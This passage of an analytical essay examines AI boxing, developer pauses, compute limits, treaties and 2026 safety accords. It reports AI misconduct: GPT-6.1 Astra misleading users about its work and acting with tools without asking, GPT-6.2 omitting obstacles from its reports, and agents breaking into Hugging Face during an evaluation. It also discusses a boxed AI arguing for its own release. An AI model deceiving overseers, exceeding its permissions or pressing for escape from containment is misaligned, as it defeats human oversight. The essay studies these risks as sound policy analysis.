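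The first builders boxed their AI, and the next ones may do the same. Keepers would then have two boxed AIs and could compare their answers or use one to check the other's proofs. This would be less useful if both had the same flaw. Waiting also lets the keepers release their AI later if they learn that a rival is about to release something worse, whereas they can't undo a release.

A box also doesn't show that the AI inside it is safe. Its builders may have boxed it because they weren't confident about its goals, and a team that releases its own AI may be reckless or have better reasons for confidence. The AI's plea isn't evidence of safety either, because a dangerous AI would make the same argument as a safe one. The keepers would need an independent reason to think p is high, such as results from the research the box was meant to allow.

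The argument is even weaker without the assumption that the freed AI would stop the other one. If the second AI appears anyway, the world has to survive both, so freeing the first can only add to the danger. The argument therefore works only for an AI that would perform a pivotal act. Every objection to pivotal acts then applies, and nobody would be able to check the plan or call it off.

Believing the argument can also make its prediction come true. Suppose ten projects have boxed AIs, and each expects one of the others to release a worse one soon. If they all accept the argument, the least patient project will release its AI first because it expected another project to do so. A project that knew the other nine were unlikely to release theirs would not have that reason to release its own.

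### GPT-6.1 Astra and the length of a pause

Companies face a milder version of the same choice when they decide whether to hold back a model while others go ahead. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that the company gave no new date. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complex jobs by itself. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, or carried on with a task without asking, even when that meant using outside tools in risky ways. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6.

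Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a fierce contest for business customers between OpenAI and Anthropic, which was days from going public. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

It is hard to tell how far the delay solved the problem. In the passages Zvi quotes from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds like a mild form of one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Since the comparison is with GPT-6, GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released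 that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the company was selling a more capable system than the one in use when it decided to wait.

The table compares the episodes.

| What the developer held back | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public access to a Mythos-class model | 7 April | 9 June | 63 |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 11 |
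| OpenAI: its next version of Astra | 28 September | 17 November | 50 |

Three episodes at two companies are too few to predict how long a developer would hold back a system it thought could kill everyone. In each case the company said it had improved its safeguards before going ahead, and none is proof that competition shortened the wait. But all three lasted weeks, while the slower defences on Toner's list take years. Both release delays were longer than OpenAI's 19-day lead in September, so a close competitor could have caught up before either ended.

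Holding back a release also leaves some of the danger in place. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that deployment rules can miss some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies using AI internally. Anthropic had been running Mythos Preview for weeks before telling the public about it. If the main fear is that an AI will act against its makers' wishes, those weeks may be more dangerous than the weeks after the announcement, when outsiders know what to look for.

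### Pausing only with a lead

Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

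This resembles the boxed AI's argument for its release, but there is a better answer here to what stopping would achieve. If a competitor is a week behind, a one-month pause gives the world at most one week before an equivalent system appears, and the paused company then has less influence over how others build theirs. With a year's lead, the same company could spend a month on safety research and still be eleven months ahead. A lead makes a pause useful, so a policy of using leads for safety research is reasonable, though limited.

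A company that is behind or level can still do some good by pausing. There is then one fewer project that might fail, and the race is less close, which in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model reduces the pressure on the leader to skip precautions. The new policy gives little weight to these benefits. It also lets the company judge what counts as a significant lead, while the company has billions of dollars at stake and cannot see what its rivals have kept private.

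By the public measures, the condition would not have held in late 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI were still level on Epoch AI's index after the November releases, according to Zvi. Since Anthropic had no significant lead, its policy would not have required it to pause. If OpenAI had followed the same rule, neither company would have had to pause, even if both thought their next models were too dangerous to build and each would have stopped if the other had agreed to.

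## Containing every capable developer

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to stop together, a third company could carry on. For boxing to protect the world, every developer able to build a dangerous system would have to keep it contained, and everyone else would have to remain unable to build or steal one. Both conditions would have to hold until someone learned to make such a system safe outside a box, or until the world's defences could cope with an unsafe one.

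Containing every capable developer's system would require extremely reliable boxes. Suppose five developers each have to contain a system for twenty years. For a 90% chance that no box ever fails, each box could have only about a 0.1% chance of failing in any year. With fifty developers, the limit would be about 0.01%. Nobody has shown that a box can be that reliable, so most proposals try to reduce the number of people who could build or obtain the system.

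| How the danger returns | What might block it | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Security that can stop a state's spies, such as RAND's SL5 | Rebuilding, and models whose weights are already public |
| Know-how spreads | Secrecy in laboratories and limits on publication | Independent rediscovery, and everything already published |
| Someone rebuilds the system | Control of chips and data centres | Running a stolen or downloaded model, which takes far fewer chips than training one |
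| A developer releases its system on purpose | An international agreement with inspections | States that refuse to join, and members that cheat |

Controlling chips gives little protection if the weights leak. An agreement against release is hard to enforce if thousands of groups can build the system in secret, so enforcing it also requires controlling chips.

### Secrecy and openness

Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, accepted that people could safely keep an AI in a virtual world if it received no information from outside. But they would want it to forecast the weather and wash the dishes. Even if everyone pledged to keep it locked up, he thought, somebody would give in to temptation and let it out. He also did not expect researchers to agree never to build it, since some would refuse and others would break their word. He therefore wanted to restrict who could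 learn how to build an AI.

His model was the classified journals of the Soviet Union, which only vetted people could read. Anyone could submit an article, and reviewers would decide how tightly to restrict access to it. He also expected governments to make unlocked computers, on which owners can run any program they like, as illegal as unlicensed guns. He would even have let secret services openly control people's computers, as long as society kept control of the secret services.

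Dobrev compared an open-source AI to a machine gun, which a child cannot build but can easily fire. The comparison fits open weights well, but published research less so. Dobrev thought that once an article described the algorithm in enough detail, writing the program would be a technical task. But a modern developer also needs a great deal of compute. Classifying new articles would not restrict access to the transformer, which is already public.

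In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom thought that sharing research and code was mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, since more people could use the technology. He worried about the period when developers come close to building very advanced AI. If everyone has the same methods, the leader's advantage shrinks, and it may lose the race if it adopts any precaution that slows development or reduces performance, and boxing does both.

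Bostrom also saw that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself, and he distinguished between kinds of openness. A developer might publish its safety techniques and goals while keeping its training methods secret. This would suit boxing, since nine careful projects gain from sharing their containment methods with a careless tenth. But some research advances both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from safety researchers, and it also made language models much more useful products.

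### From banning fast computers to counting operations

Proposals to control hardware are older than the current AI boom. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one from Anthony Berglas, who wanted governments to outlaw more powerful computers, make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. He later concluded that nobody could restrict hardware effectively. Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology, was more optimistic because faster chips come from a small number of very expensive factories, which governments can find and regulate and nobody could build in secret.

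Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general but thought giving up AGI was not viable, because no society had permanently given up anything so useful for so many purposes. Western countries had reasonable alternatives to the pesticide DDT when they stopped using it, but there are probably none to AGI.

Branwen's point has since become more important. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. This allowed the United States to start restricting sales of AI chips to China in 2022. Such restrictions do not stop every shipment, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

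Governments have also begun to base legal requirements on the amount of computation used to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Neither rule capped computation, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The owners of large computing facilities would report their use to an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and the agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved.

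### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid anyone to build a superintelligence, so no one would need to box one. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous model exists, authorities have to control who runs it as well as who trains models, which is much more intrusive.

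The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million and one of 10²² about $14,000. The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

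To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblower reports, and track new ones from the factory. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

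Even a cluster of 16 chips could be dangerous. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, it would reach 10²² operations in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. It also has twice as many chips as the server that could run a stolen model with a trillion weights. The treaty therefore depends on there being no dangerous model to steal. Since the treaty was written, GLM-5.3 has attacked up-to-date versions of Firefox, and anyone can download its weights.

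### Why the limits have to fall

A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed to rebuild a system. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a limit F has to fall to F/gᵗ after t years to keep blocking that capability. The number of chips people may keep unmonitored has to fall at the same rate. The table uses estimates of g from the earlier discussion of rebuild costs, plus an invented figure of 1.2 for a world that has almost stopped research into better methods.

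| g | Time for the 10²⁴ ban to fall to 10²² | Time for the 16-chip limit to fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1 year |

Scher and colleagues use a g of 3 and conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think monitoring them would be wrong. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, which equals nearly two years of average progress. An agency that reviewed its limits once a year could therefore update them far too late.

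So they would also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable or undermines the treaty's inspections. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 ways to check compliance but takes no position on which research to prohibit.

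It would be hard to separate banned research from allowed research. Much of the past reduction in the computing power needed for training seems to have come from better training text, so a ban on research into more efficient training might have to cover people who clean up data. Allowed research on self-driving cars, for example, could produce a method that also improves general models. But if the coalition didn't restrict research, it would have to choose between monitoring home computers and letting the treaty fail.

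Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until people learn how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement with China that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against states that refused to join, and it could escalate to disrupting their projects. When they published the plan in November 2025, they acknowledged that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

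They also concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive if someone is likely to build superintelligence. If it turns out to be impossible, or much further away than they fear, the world will have accepted decades of new surveillance for little benefit.

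AI might make inspections easier to accept. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Carl Shulman suggested using AIs as inspectors that could see everything but report only treaty violations, so that a state could admit them without revealing its secrets. Each inspector would be a boxed AI with a very narrow output. Each government would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

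### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang did not want to rely on a treaty of this kind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI projects before letting it gain permanent dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying, move to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to seek dominance.

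"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes combining deterrence with a programme to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would record the location of every advanced AI chip, much as they account for uranium, and chips might stop working if somebody moved them to an unapproved place. Laboratories would protect their weights against theft and build safeguards into their models.

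Their deterrent works without trust or signatures, so it can apply to the rivals that are hardest to bind by treaty. But a state has to recognise a dangerous project in time. A missile launch is visible within minutes, while a data centre where a training breakthrough is under way may look from outside like any other busy one. A government could therefore act too late to stop the project, or act too early and attack another country over a false alarm. The risk of war is greatest when two nuclear powers are close together in the race. The threat also has little effect on undetected projects, and it deters bids for power better than it deters carelessness.

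Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay he published on 22 November 2026, where he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, a balance between rival states would not be enough, because each could still lose control of its own system.

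### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if the number of people able to cause a catastrophe kept growing. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have controlled those materials, and among billions of people a few would have used them to cause an explosion.

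His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce such a technology and make devastation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. Today, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can make all states cooperate, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. An AI that only five companies can afford to train does not yet fit his example. It would come closer as the cost of rebuilding it fell, and a dangerous model that anyone could train on one chip would fit well.

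Bostrom described an extreme remedy he called a high-tech panopticon. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for signs that the wearer was making a forbidden weapon, and officials would review suspicious cases and send help or police. He used this example to show what complete prevention might require, and he discussed how badly it could go wrong. Such surveillance might not be justified even if the world is vulnerable.

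Even if the software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officials would have to deal with about 8,000 innocent people daily. The greater objection is that a system meant to prevent one catastrophe might make a permanent dictatorship possible. A government that could hear every conversation could identify its opponents before they organised, and if the system covered the whole world, nobody could oppose it from abroad. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite Mark Walker, who expected people to sabotage any surveillance system that invaded their privacy too much.

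### The case for widespread defence

Other writers think that trying to keep AI in a few hands is a mistake. They start from Toner's objection that rules against proliferation have to cover more and more people as costs fall. A control that works for ten years and then fails may leave the world no better prepared, whereas a repaired program or a stockpile of masks stays useful when the next model appears.

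In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann looked for ways to reduce the dangers of advanced technology without a central authority, which they considered dangerous in itself. If one group seems about to gain decisive control, its rivals have a reason to attack while they still can. A world with many independent centres of power gives no group the chance to gain such control, and it can survive the failure of any one centre.

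They thought this would work only if computers were far more secure. Today, a single flaw often gives an attacker control of a whole machine. They favoured designs in which each program can access only the files and functions it needs. They also favoured software such as seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have proved mathematically that it behaves as specified. Such a proof holds however clever the AI is, provided that the specification and the hardware are right. An AI that breaks into one component would then gain only what that component could reach. This resembles boxing, but defenders would apply it to every system worth attacking, so it would also work against an AI that nobody had boxed.

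Advocates of open weights add that defenders need good models too. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater compute to hold off criminals. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from capable states, which could steal them, so it would mainly deny them to small companies and universities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that restrictions on proliferation are hard to enforce and make the world more fragile, because a few suppliers become single points of failure. Many independent researchers can also examine an open model for faults that its maker missed or chose not to disclose.

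This argument is strong for computer security. Defenders can test their software before releasing it, and one repair can protect millions of users at once. Scher and colleagues reply that other technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker so strongly that no affordable defence exists. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a head start. Rewriting the world's software to the standard of seL4 would take far longer than the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

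Zuckerberg himself became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Such caution is hard to avoid once a developer takes seriously the possibility that a model might act against everyone's wishes. A developer that has misjudged a closed model can switch it off, but one that has published the model's weights can never box it again. The case for openness is therefore strong for models the world can already defend itself against, but weak for the first system that might be beyond those defences.

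### Agreements and promises in 2026

Governments and companies took several collective steps in the autumn of 2026, but none went as far as a treaty. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* has no legal force, and neither does *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators might tell the public about a failing box sooner than a company would. Coordinating the pace would be harder, because competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law.

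At the end of September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI audits complained of a loophole over who checks the auditors. All six companies are American, so the accord does not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

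On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then, they were also to announce how they would introduce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Such controls are close to what the boxing literature calls containment, but the companies set the standards, and the accord has no legal penalty for missing them.

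In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Before travelling to China that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also aim to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. If an AI escaped, each government could use the incident channel to warn the other, which might keep them from mistaking the AI's attacks for an act of war.

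Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA found no written statement that mentioned this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But Bessent also said that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. An agreement about military decisions would not slow the race between the two countries or oblige anyone to contain a system in a laboratory.

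Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Unlike the accord, these restrictions are binding. They may delay Chinese developers in rebuilding the system, but they don't require American laboratories to contain any AI system.

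### Whether the law requires a box

None of these collective measures legally binds a developer to contain a dangerous system, though some existing laws come closer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A company that violates its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law lets each company decide how strong its containment should be.

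The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce those risks and to protect the models and their hardware against cyberattacks. The Act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so it may not cover a system that its developer keeps boxed and uses only internally.

The American bills also have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, so the bill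 might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It would also exempt a boxed system without customers, however dangerous.

Another bill would go much further by banning superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed it in September (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new federal department would police the industry. Like MIRI's treaty, the bill would forbid superintelligence instead of requiring developers to box it, but an American law could not stop a laboratory in another country.

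Congress may also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A later summary from one sponsor describes a version that would keep more protective state laws, but she had not yet published a revised text.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and AP expects them to try to regulate AI, perhaps with some Republican help (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" rules but not ones that destroy trillions of dollars in value. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house. If every member voted, the majorities that Lau and colleagues report would leave Democrats 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House.
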